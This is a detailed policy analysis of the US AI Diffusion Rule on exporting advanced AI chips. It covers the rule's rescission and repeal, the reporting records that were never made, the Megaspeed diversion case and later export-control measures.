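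The EU also objected on legal grounds. Goods can normally move freely within its single market, but the rule put 17 of its 27 members in the middle tier, so chips could not have moved freely from France to Poland. A Polish company could not have used AIA even for a data center in Paris.

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had "inexplicably" put more than twenty NATO allies in the middle tier. The correct number is 19, still more than half the alliance. The association asked BIS to use the EAR's existing country groups, which companies knew and which took account of security risks and membership of export control agreements.

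In Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule as taking account of "the desire of our allies to share in the benefits of this technology". A middle-tier government could also ask for up to twice its allocation in return for security assurances. This gave Poland a way to get more chips, but no reason why it had to bargain for them when Spain did not.

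Anthropic proposed keeping the tiers but letting countries move between them if they had strong data-center security and controls on technology. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

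### Complaints about how the caps worked

Every middle-tier country had the same allocation of about 50,000 H100s, whatever its population. The Semiconductor Industry Association used India and Luxembourg to show how uneven this was. The allocation came to one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg.

The association also expected companies to apply for licenses early, and for more chips than they needed, to secure a share of the cap or keep competitors out. Each application needed a purchase order, but this was a weak safeguard because the order could be conditional on BIS granting the license. A single large cloud company could have used up a country's allocation, though chips bought by a company with UVEU status would not have counted toward it.

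The association also thought UVEU status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies and hurt smaller American ones. Oracle would probably have qualified, but Glueck rejected the idea that the rule protected the company from foreign competition.

The association also said that the rule could count the same chips more than once. A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into separate dies and then package, often in another country. Under the companion rule of 16 January 2025, BIS presumed that logic wafers and dies made with advanced production methods were advanced AI chips, so their TPP could count against the cap of each country they passed through. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million to the national totals.

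The ACM exception would have prevented much of this, since shipments under it did not count toward the caps. But it did not cover bare chips from designers without BIS approval or authorization. The factory could not rely on specifications from designers that were not on the approved list, so according to the association it would have had no way to calculate the TPP that BIS wanted.

The association considered the LPP limit of 26.9 million TPP a year too low, because some of its members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. A buyer would reach the limit with about 425 chips that each had four times the H100's TPP. Anthropic considered the limit too high and warned in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that smugglers could make several purchases just under it.

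Anthropic's description makes the exception sound looser than it was. The limit covered everything that a parent company and its subsidiaries bought in a year, so a smuggler would have needed several companies with no common parent. This was possible, since Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in other countries. Twenty such companies could have bought about 34,000 H100s a year, enough to reach the rule's training threshold in 90 days if someone combined the chips. A lower limit would also have given BIS more information, because license applications, unlike LPP certificates, included quantities.

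### The case for keeping the limits

Supporters of the limits wanted to stop smuggling and to influence where companies built data centers. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) observed that data centers tend to go where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer incentives. Those governments may not be reliable partners of the United States, and China may have influence in their countries.

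Anthropic predicted that without controls, AI data centers would move abroad as chip manufacturing had. The US share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Anthropic warned that within three to five years, the United States might depend on foreign data centers to run its AI models and perhaps to train them. In July 2025, a Democratic and a Republican senator asked the Trump administration to keep the incentives for building data centers at home in any replacement for the rule (Warren and Rounds, 2025).

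Without the rule in force, the US share of the world's new computing power kept rising into 2026, the opposite of what Anthropic forecast. The three to five years its forecast covers are not over, and large foreign projects take time to build, but so far the forecast has been no more accurate than Oracle's.

On smuggling, Anthropic argued that a worldwide license requirement would make it harder for shell companies to buy chips in countries without controls. One of its examples is weak because the 53,000 chips that smugglers sent to China through a South Korean company were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, far too little for advanced AI chips. It also cites a more relevant case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips.

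Anthropic also asked the administration not to pause the rule while revising it, arguing that Chinese companies would use the delay to stockpile chips. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune. Anthropic needed computing power, which was scarce, and the rule would have kept more chips in the country.

### Complaints about the paperwork

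BIS had estimated that the filings would take companies about 1,200 hours in total, which is very little for an industry of this size, but the Semiconductor Industry Association expected heavy recordkeeping and transaction monitoring. The association also doubted that BIS had enough staff to run the rule while the federal government was cutting jobs.

The association also objected to the records that ACM required when companies in the same group shipped chips to each other. It called these unnecessary because some other license exceptions did not require them. It also opposed LPP's ban on sales through distributors, which was meant to keep the final user's identity clear. It said a manufacturer usually knows the final user anyway, because it has to know the data center's network and power needs to supply the right products.

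It also objected that LPP gave "ultimate consignee" a new meaning. Elsewhere in the EAR the term means the main party abroad that receives the goods, but under LPP it meant the ultimate parent company. An export declaration and an LPP certificate for the same chips could therefore have named different companies, which would have caused trouble for both exporters and BIS.

Glueck's objections were more about security standards than inventories. The draft he discussed would have required data centers with UVEU status to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified data and undergo annual outside audits. He argued that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet this standard and had no reason to.

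Glueck also came closest to proposing reports without caps. He wanted the government to identify the largest clusters, who controlled them and who their customers were, and to regulate only those that raised security concerns. BIS would have learned more about customers from this than from the rule's twice-yearly inventories. But he did not propose a form, a filing date or a duty to report.

He thought large data centers would be easy to find because they use so much electricity. That is probably true of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. But the 32,500 H100s that could reach the training threshold in 90 days would need roughly 45 megawatts, including cooling, and other industrial sites use as much. Electricity use also doesn't reveal who a data center's customers are.

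The other proposals tied better information to some form of limit. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* recommended location verification, meaning technical ways to check where a chip is after it is sold. The table compares the main proposals.

| Source | Limits on sales | Information and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Rethink the caps and use existing country groups | Simplify the requirements |
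| Glueck | Restrict only high-risk uses and very large users | Identify the largest clusters, their owners and their customers |
| Anthropic | Keep the caps, but let countries earn more chips | Require licenses for more small purchases and give BIS more money |
| IAPS | Steer chips to allies, with strict limits for countries that do not uphold US controls | Verify the location of chips |

### A new rule in an administration's last week

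BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency considers public comments. Nvidia complained that officials had "drafted in secret" more than 200 pages of regulation. John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in Mobile World Live that the government had rushed the rule out "without any meaningful input from industry".

Companies had some chance to object beforehand. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, had written to the administration in December with four other trade associations. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule. In reply to the charge of haste, Gibson Dunn described the rule as "the product of a broad interagency process" and expected the concerns behind it to matter to Trump's officials too.

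The rule went through a broad process within the government, but BIS did not first publish a draft for comment. If it had, exporters would probably have noticed the drafting mistakes in the LPP notice requirement and the twice-yearly inventory, and BIS could have corrected them before the rule took legal effect.

BIS did invite comments after publication, with a deadline of 15 May 2025, the day companies had to comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed a month early to give the new administration time to act. The docket had 67 comments by 16 May, according to the Federal Register (2025), but BIS had already announced its decision to drop the rule.

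### The decision of May 2025

The delay before companies had to comply gave the Trump administration almost four months to decide what to do. Its 23 January order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI gave opponents a new argument, and the Semiconductor Industry Association cited the order in its comment. In February, Glueck argued in *America Last* (2025) that the technology industry and "China hawks" agreed that beating China in AI was important.

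In spring 2025, officials were still describing a replacement. Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler" one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Citing Bloomberg, Szkutak (2025) expected the new approach to depend on direct negotiations with countries, in *Trump admin officially rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rules*. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda was more cautious, stating that BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined one. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes the agenda entry.

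On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced in a press release that Commerce had "initiated a rescission" of the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). By 16 May, BIS had changed the wording to "announced a rescission" in an updated release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Under either wording, BIS still had to publish a regulation to formally repeal the rule. In the meantime, Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it.

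BIS's reasons for dropping the rule closely matched the critics' complaints. It said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not distinguish the burden of the caps from the burden of the reports.

The administration was also pursuing chip deals abroad. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the announcement that the rule would be dropped coincided with President Trump's visit to the UAE, where the two countries announced a huge AI campus that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Even with security assurances, the UAE could have received no more than about 100,000 H100s under license. The rest would have had to go to companies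 with UVEU or NVEU status, within those companies' own limits. The timing doesn't prove that the project caused the decision, but it shows how soon the caps would have interfered with the administration's plans.

Commerce considered worldwide licensing again after dropping the Biden rule. By early 2026 it had drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*). Approval would have depended partly on how much computing power each buyer wanted. The government withdrew the draft in March, shortly after Commerce called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous".

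## What information was lost when the rule went unenforced?

When BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the US government mostly lost records that companies would otherwise have made, above all twice-yearly inventories of data centers, the first of which would have been due on 1 August 2025. It lost little information that it already had. BIS may also have missed some license applications that its older rules required, because exporters disagreed about whether they still needed a license to sell to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

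### In the regulations but not enforced

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after companies were due to start complying. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that the text would remain there until the department formally repealed it. A few weeks later, BIS seemed close to finishing the repeal. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule on 26 February to the White House office that reviews regulations, but the office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it.

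Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. If it was, Commerce had to send it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it could take effect. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in its decision of 12 May 2026, because Commerce had set aside the Diffusion Rule's "licensing, reporting, compliance, and license-exception eligibility requirements" for everyone. GAO compared the announcement to an earlier case, in which the credit union regulator had told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had decided in that case that dropping the reporting duty changed the credit unions' obligations.

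The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. But Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, and they expected its decision to have little practical effect beyond adding to the confusion. The rule still required a company shipping H100s to Poland that summer to get authorization, but BIS had promised not to enforce it.

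### Did Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a license?

The confusion was most serious for overseas companies with Chinese parents. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had required a license to sell them advanced chips, wherever they were, since 17 November 2023. That requirement was in section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with particular end users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about advanced AI chips into section 742.6 and merged it with the new requirement for a license to ship to any country. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters had to work out whether the older requirement had been suspended too.

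The table shows what a seller needed to ship H100s to two buyers in Singapore, one with a parent company in Beijing and one with no foreign parent.

| Period | Chinese-owned buyer | Singaporean-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | License, under section 744.23 | No license |
| The AI Diffusion Rule as written | License, under section 742.6 | LPP, NVEU status or a license |
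| May 2025 to November 2026, according to BIS | License, under section 742.6 | No license |
| From 19 November 2026 | License | License, because BIS added Singapore to the countries that need one |

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers had never lapsed. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule didn't cover it. It was still unclear whether the guidance applied to servers and other products that contain the chips but fall under different control entries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed on 17 June that it did.

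Some people in Washington thought BIS had left a gap. Two days before the guidance, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The memo claimed that Chinese companies now had effectively unrestricted access to the most advanced chips. Tech Times also relayed a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials spent the following week arguing about whether their own policy had created a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only a little over a year passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

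BIS has the better legal argument. The regulations required a license for these sales throughout, first in one section and then in the other. Under the opposite reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would, oddly, have needed a license for a weaker chip but not for an H100, because the rule moved only the requirement for the most powerful chips. Lawyers could work this out at the time. A May 2025 client alert, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, told exporters that companies with a parent in China still needed licenses worldwide.

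But a clear legal position doesn't show that exporters followed it. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring described the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS also told "bona fide operators of data centers", a term it didn't define, that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. It would have had little reason to add this unless it thought some data centers had received chips without the necessary license. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warned that BIS could now penalize unlicensed sales under strict liability, so an exporter's honest mistake would be no defense.

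BIS may have lost information that it used to receive, most clearly when an exporter thought it needed no license. That exporter would not have applied, so BIS would not have learned the buyer's name, the quantity or the intended use. BIS's guidance does not estimate how many such sales took place.

### What BIS deleted in November 2026, and what it kept

BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The new regulation runs to 30 pages, starting at 91 FR 74970, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, who lists the deletions section by section:

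- the worldwide license requirement in section 742.6
- the exceptions AIA and LPP
- supplement no. 5 to part 740, which contained the list of favored countries
- the authorization for data centers as validated end users, in section 748.15
- the controls on model weights, including their control entry, their foreign direct product rule and the warning signs that exporters had to look for

Without these provisions, the categories that had organized the rule's records (listed countries, national allocations, UVEUs and NVEUs) no longer existed. The deletion in section 748.15 may have removed more than the AI Diffusion Rule had added, because BIS had put its original data-center program there in October 2024. If Gayed's description is accurate, BIS also removed the older requirement that approved data centers report their current customers twice a year.

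Morrison Foerster identifies two important parts of the rule that BIS kept, although Gayed describes the entire rule as repealed. One is ACM, the exception for companies that make or store chips, so suppliers that use it must still keep their counts for each facility. The exception may have become more useful, because BIS began requiring licenses for Malaysia and other countries where companies assemble and test electronics.

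The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, so BIS can claim authority over a chip made in Taiwan with US technology wherever it goes, including places that need no license. This gives BIS a legal basis to demand a company's records about a shipment from Taiwan to Poland, and to restrict what the buyer later does with the chips. But the rule doesn't require anyone to tell BIS about the shipment.

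### The records that companies never made

The table lists the main records companies would have produced between 15 May 2025 and the repeal, and the information BIS could still get without them.

| Route | Missing records | What BIS could still get |
|---|---|---|
| UVEU | Inventories due on 1 August 2025, 1 February 2026 and 1 August 2026; notices of new data centers and of moves between countries | Sales records, if it asked for them |
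| NVEU | The same three inventories; lists of customers in applications | Sales records, if it asked for them |
| Individual license | Applications with purchase orders and total TPP, for countries that had not needed a license before | Applications for the roughly 40 countries under the older controls, and for Chinese-owned buyers |
| LPP | A certificate after each shipment; notices of large shipments and of buyers reaching the yearly limit | Export declarations, if the chips left the United States |
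| AIA | Certificates from buyers of 253 million TPP or more | Export declarations, if the chips left the United States |
| ACM | Suppliers' counts for each facility, updated at least every six months and kept on file | Invoices and shipping documents, if it asked for them |

The inventories were the largest loss. If the five biggest owners of AI chips had become UVEUs, their February 2026 reports could have covered about 14 million H100-equivalents. The August 2025 reports would probably have covered far fewer, because companies first had to apply and pass a multi-agency review, and BIS could hardly have finished many reviews in the 11 weeks after the compliance date.

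It is unclear whether BIS approved any UVEU or NVEU. Neither GAO's decision nor BIS's May 2026 guidance mentions one, and the November 2026 regulation states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. An approval is therefore unlikely, but a decision not to enforce duties doesn't by itself withdraw a permission. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the reporting dates were still in the regulations in August 2026, so a company with an approval would still have had a written duty to file, even if BIS didn't intend to pursue it for not filing. But without the worldwide license requirement, most data-center owners had little reason to apply.

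The missing license applications were for exports to about 100 countries. The middle tier had roughly 120 countries, but exports to around 18 of them, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, already required a license under the October 2023 controls. BIS continued to receive applications for those countries, but received none for countries such as India, Poland and Malaysia unless the buyer had a parent company in an embargoed country. The public dashboard of national allocations also lost its purpose, since BIS wasn't counting licenses against the allocations.

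The government kept most of the information it had been receiving. Exporters still declared shipments leaving the United States in AES. They would have marked a shipment to a Mumbai university "no license required" instead of using the code for LPP, so an official could still see the sale but not which of the rule's routes the seller would have used. The original data-center program might be an exception. If BIS had approved a data center under it, the repeal would have ended a series of reports about chips and customers, but Gayed's and Morrison Foerster's accounts of the repeal mention no such approval.

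BIS could still reconstruct part of what it missed. Under the EAR's five-year recordkeeping rule, a supplier that sold servers to Malaysia in June 2025 should have the invoices until June 2030. With enough staff, BIS could collect these invoices from Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors, and add up the sales to each country.

The inventories would be much harder to reconstruct. Sales records don't show how many chips later failed or which buildings they were later moved to. They also don't cover chips that American companies bought and installed in the United States. A company might have this information in its own systems, but the EAR wouldn't normally require it to keep records of a server that never crossed a border.

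A new inventory could show where chips are now, but it couldn't fully replace the missing inventories. Suppose a data center bought 12,000 H100s in 2025 and sold 3,000 to an unknown buyer that winter. An inspector who counts 9,000 in 2027 can't tell whether the rest failed, moved or went to China unless the owner has kept honest records. With inventories from August 2025 and February 2026, the inspector would at least know which six months the number fell in, or could prove that one of the reports was false. Companies sold about 8 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025 alone, so a count that starts later will include many chips with incomplete histories.

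### Would the records have exposed Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a useful test because US officials suspected it of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole?*, citing CNN, reports that Megaspeed grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's largest buyers of American chips. The most serious published claim, made by The Information and relayed in Rest of World's *How Jensen Huang’s exit from Nvidia impacts China’s AI supply chain*, is that a former Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and some older A100s into China.

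That number is an allegation, and it is much higher than Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents for the case. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against the company in a joint statement in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

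According to the official chronology in the statement, Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police to check whether the chips were there. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, as reported by Business Today and Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the departments do not reveal what the agents found.

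Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its list of companies that need a license for US goods, until 23 November 2026. It also added six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Megaspeed's listing shows why it mattered that BIS had kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out a footnote that normally extends such a listing to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, McGuire argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying them. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports a BIS spokesperson's reply that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made. BIS seems right about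 these chips, because the rule it kept already covers them everywhere. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the omission could matter more for less powerful chips.

**What the rule would have required.** The answer depends on who owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers had needed a license since November 2023, with or without the AI Diffusion Rule. If its ultimate parent was in Singapore, its suppliers would have had three options from May 2025:

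- Under LPP, they could have sold it about 1,700 H100s a year. BIS would have received certificates naming the parent company, but no quantities.
- With individual licenses, they would have had to file purchase orders and compete for the allocation of about 50,000 H100s in each country. It would have taken almost five countries' full allocations to cover 240,000 H100s.
- As an NVEU, Megaspeed would have had to disclose its owners, customers and data centers, and then report its chips twice a year. Singapore's government would also have needed an arrangement with the United States.

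BIS would probably have refused the second and third options, since it was already investigating the company. Enforcing the rule would therefore have given BIS a chance to block large purchases as well as record them. BIS would also have had any license applications in its own files. Instead, investigators had to request the sales records from Nvidia in May 2025, the year after they opened the case.

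The rule, however, came too late to catch most of what officials suspected. Commerce opened its investigation before BIS published the rule, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after companies would have had to comply. Only an NVEU's inventory would have included chips from earlier years, and Megaspeed could have avoided filing one by not applying for NVEU status.

BIS might have learned more from the rule after June 2025. Nvidia's "no sell" list didn't bind every distributor that already had chips in stock. If a distributor believed that Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, it could sell servers to the company in Singapore without telling BIS. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, that sale would have needed a license, because the LPP license exception didn't cover distributors or transfers within a country. An application naming Megaspeed would have alerted BIS. A distributor that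 meant to break the law would not have applied, but BIS could then have prosecuted it for the unlicensed sale without proving that the chips had gone to China or that the buyer's parent was Chinese.

Suppose Megaspeed had become an NVEU before officials suspected it, had bought 100,000 H100s and had secretly sent 60,000 to China. If its inventory had listed only the remaining 40,000, BIS would have noticed the difference from the suppliers' records. A company hiding a crime would more likely have reported all 100,000, and investigators would then have had to visit the data centers and count the machines. They actually made such a visit in June 2025, but without an inventory. A list of sites with the number of chips at each would have given them something specific to check.

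The inventories would have been even less useful if Chinese customers had rented the chips and left them in Southeast Asia, because an accurate inventory would have shown every chip where it was supposed to be, but not who was using it. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports in a November 2026 letter to Commerce that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

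## Which later measures collect the same information?

No measure since May 2025 has replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly inventories of data centers. The US government has instead relied on individual licenses, each describing one planned sale, and on checks that sellers carry out and keep on file. Some newer measures record information that the inventories left out, such as which companies rent the chips, but most of them cover only a few countries or kinds of buyer.

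### Guidance on diversion

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would drop the rule and published guidance on keeping advanced AI chips from reaching China through other countries. The guidance listed warning signs, such as a data center that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered. It also advised sellers to check where a new customer's parent company was headquartered.

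A seller that followed this advice would learn some of what an NVEU applicant had to tell BIS, including who owned the buyer. The guidance applied even to sales in India or Poland, where BIS was not enforcing a license requirement. But it created no form or filing date, so BIS would see the seller's findings only if it asked for them or if the seller decided it needed a license and applied.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

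The UAE and Saudi Arabia came under the chip controls in October 2023, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes, so BIS was already receiving license applications for them. In November 2025, Commerce authorized G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300, a newer Nvidia product than the B200, has at least the B200's TPP of about 36,000. The ceiling on each approval was therefore at least 1.26 billion TPP, well above the AI Diffusion Rule's national allocation of 790 million. Commerce made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not specify what the two companies had to report.

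In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the UAE's most important buyers of advanced AI chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies, receive these chips without a license. It also exempts two UAE companies, G42 and Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else still needs a license, and BIS kept this arrangement in its November 2026 rule.

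Because of the change, BIS gets less information about the buyers most likely to build large clusters. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, G42 would probably have become an NVEU and reported its chips twice a year. It can now receive any number of chips without an application. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* reproduces the list of approved recipients, which has a column for addresses, but BIS has left that column blank for both UAE companies. AES will have no record of a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

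BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who could visit data centers but would have no inventory to check the machines against. BIS will have another chance to ask questions in spring 2027, because G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April unless it decides otherwise. According to the Federal Register, the two will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by then.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable list, so sellers must apply for licenses. In August 2026, the regulations still required applicants to state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile. Even if BIS has since removed that requirement, officials could calculate the figure from the rest of the application.

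### Sales to China

In January 2026, BIS began to ask for more information about a single sale than it ever had under the AI Diffusion Rule. It did so for sales to China, the country the rule was most intended to keep chips from. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, meets both conditions, but the B200 does not.

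The applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. The total TPP of that model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the TPP shipped to American customers since the model went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive 500,000. Those 500,000 chips would total about 7.9 billion TPP, or ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's allocation for a middle-tier country.

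The volume limit gives BIS a figure for domestic sales, which the AI Diffusion Rule did not require. The figure covers all American customers, but only for one chip model at a time, and it does not show which companies bought the chips or where they installed them.

BIS also requires an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to confirm the chips' performance, including their TPP and memory bandwidth, before each shipment leaves the United States. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS. This is an improvement on the AI Diffusion Rule, which relied on the companies' own statements. But the laboratory may test a sample of its choosing, and it has to confirm only what kind of chips they are, not count them.

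The laboratory must also test the chips in the United States, and the case-by-case policy covers only exports from there, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Every approved shipment should therefore appear in AES. BIS would still presume denial of an application to ship the same H200s directly from Taiwan.

Applicants must also list any companies expected to rent the chips remotely that are located, or have a parent company, in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. They must describe how the buyer will check its customers and secure the building. These requirements come close to collecting the customer information that the AI Diffusion Rule's inventories lacked. But the list covers intended customers at the time of the application, and the seller will usually have to get it from the buyer. The regulation does not require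 the buyer to report later how many chips it still has.

BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of what applicants certify. It expected 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra work for companies at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time for nine certifications with supporting data.

### The worldwide draft withdrawn in March 2026

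The draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 would have come closest to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide reach. Its requirements reportedly increased with the size of the purchase, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, and included on-site inspections.

A thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of at least 36 million, so the lower step was above LPP's yearly limit of 26.9 million. The upper step was at least 7.2 billion TPP, more than an NVEU could ever have installed in one country under the AI Diffusion Rule. The draft would therefore have allowed larger foreign clusters than that rule allowed most buyers, and would have given officials a way to check them.

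The inspections would have given BIS the outside check on chip counts that the 2025 rule lacked, though export licenses would still not have covered chips sold within the United States. The draft never took effect, so it produced no records.

### Licenses for five more countries

BIS chose a narrower approach in November 2026. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*, citing Bloomberg, described an earlier draft from July 2025 that covered Malaysia and Thailand. The final rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

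BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The five have no national allocations, so BIS no longer needs a running total for each country, though it could calculate one by adding up the licenses.

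The new requirement gives BIS better information about small buyers than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. A Malaysian university that wanted one server could have used LPP, whose certificates had no space for a quantity. Its supplier now has to apply for a license and state the quantity. BIS gets less information about large Malaysian data-center companies, because a license application covers only the chips in one order, while an NVEU's inventory would have covered its whole stock.

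The license requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In return, the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips has to report to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster.

This report is the closest successor to the UVEU inventory, since it covers American cloud companies' data centers abroad. But it comes from the supplier, which knows what it delivered, not how many of the chips still work or whether the owner has moved them. BIS would also have to combine reports from every supplier to find one company's total purchases. BIS can tally deliveries to each data center if the reports give the model, quantity and address, but if they only name the buyer and describe the goods, they will add little more than the AIA certificates would have.

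The reports also cover only a small part of what these companies own. The hypothetical American cloud company has 10 billion TPP worldwide, including 700 million in Malaysia and 650 million in Brazil. As a UVEU, it would have had to report all 10 billion. If it built the same data centers from scratch under the November 2026 rule, its suppliers would report 1.35 billion, or 13.5 percent. They would report nothing under this provision for India, Ireland, Japan or the United States.

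### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The other main control in the November 2026 rule concerns the companies that use the chips. A seller needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. This applies whether the customers rent the capacity directly or through an intermediary.

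According to the law firms' accounts, the control applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A data center in France could therefore need a license because of its Chinese customers, even though its location in France doesn't require one. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the control as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

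The threshold is low compared with a frontier training run. At 40 percent of top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's training threshold. BIS also counts data centers together if their owners have networked them to work as one, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. But a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centers, or 14,000 in all, without any of them reaching the threshold through that customer alone. This would be a poor way to train one large model, but it could be enough for running models or for many smaller experiments.

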